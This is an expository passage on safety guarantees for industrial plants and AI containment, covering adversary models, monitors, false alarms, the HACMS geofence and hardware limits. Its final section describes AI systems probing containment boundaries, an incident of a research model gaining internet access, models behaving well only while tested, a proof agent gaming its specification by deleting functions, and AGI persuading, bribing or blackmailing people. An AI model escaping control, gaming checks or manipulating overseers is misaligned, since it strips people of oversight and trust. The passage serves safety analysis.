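Engineers can make a safety guarantee cover attackers by assuming that an attacker may take any action within stated limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system stays safe in every case. HACMS did this for software by letting the red team run any program in its partition.

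A guarantee that holds even if an attacker rewrites the control program requires a larger proof and often a more expensive plant. The ten valves on a pipe have 11 possible settings if the program works, and 1,024 if an attacker can rewrite it. If the order of settings matters, there are 121 sequences of two settings in the first case and more than a million in the second. Some of the extra cases will probably be unsafe, so engineers must change the plant before they can prove it safe. For the vessel with three inlets, they would have to fit a relief valve three times as large. The proof also assumes that the stated limits hold, but someone with a wrench may be able to exceed them.

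Another repair is to monitor closure and stop the plant when closure fails. If stopping is safe, only the failures that the monitor misses or detects too late still matter. If closure fails once in 1,000 years and the monitor catches 90 per cent of failures in time, the second term of the bound falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. However, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of attacks in tests may do much worse against an attacker who has studied it.

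Monitoring also causes false alarms. With one false alarm a year and one real failure every 1,000 years, staff would see about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure. Operators at the Saudi refinery had less reason to distrust alarms, yet they had learned to dismiss a correct warning. If every alarm stopped the plant automatically, staff could not ignore it, but each false alarm would interrupt production, and an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose.

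HACMS monitored where the aircraft went instead of whether the assumptions behind the guarantee held. Its geofence, a program that keeps an aircraft within a set area, overrides the other software if that software would take the aircraft outside the area, whether the cause is an attack or a bug. Engineers had proved the geofence correct and used the seL4 microkernel to protect it from tampering. The guarantee still depends on the sensors, because the geofence needs accurate position readings.

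The most cautious way to repair a safety guarantee is to prove only what non-programmable hardware, such as a relief valve, enforces. The proof then still depends on assumptions about physical access, wear and correct design, but an inspector can check these more easily than the security of a whole network.

A safety guarantee in a controlled environment is limited because it does not cover the plant's output. Hardware can enforce limits on pressure, speed or the direction of data, but no mechanical device can block bad advice. Hardware is also slow and costly to change when the process changes.

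### When the AI system is the adversary

An AI system inside a plant or laboratory may look for gaps in the boundary if it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

A thousand successful tests of a valve are strong evidence that it will close the next time it has to, because a valve works the same way in a test as in an emergency. Tests are weaker evidence about an AI system because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, it might recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts.

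An AI system that writes proofs might also satisfy the specification in a way nobody wanted. When the OSS-Verify agent finds a real bug, it may change the library and prove the corrected version, but it could also make its task easier by removing the functions that might crash. According to Lim and colleagues, the project discourages this by penalising changes, rewarding the agent for proving which inputs a change affects, and auditing every change.

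The second phase of HACMS is the closest available test of whether a boundary can contain an adversary inside it. But the red team's partition needed only a few narrow channels to the rest of the aircraft, whereas the boundary around an AI system has to let out the answers people use it for. An AI system inside a plant could send anything out through a data diode that points outward. Reversing the diode would confine the system, but would also make it useless to anyone outside.

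The people who receive an AI system's answers are also part of the boundary. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail them, so they oppose giving small groups the power to cause a catastrophe. They would require the system to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple machine to check the proof before anyone could carry out the action. The system's motives would then matter less, but the method works only for actions whose dangers people can specify, such as opening a valve, and only while nobody can bypass the checking machine.
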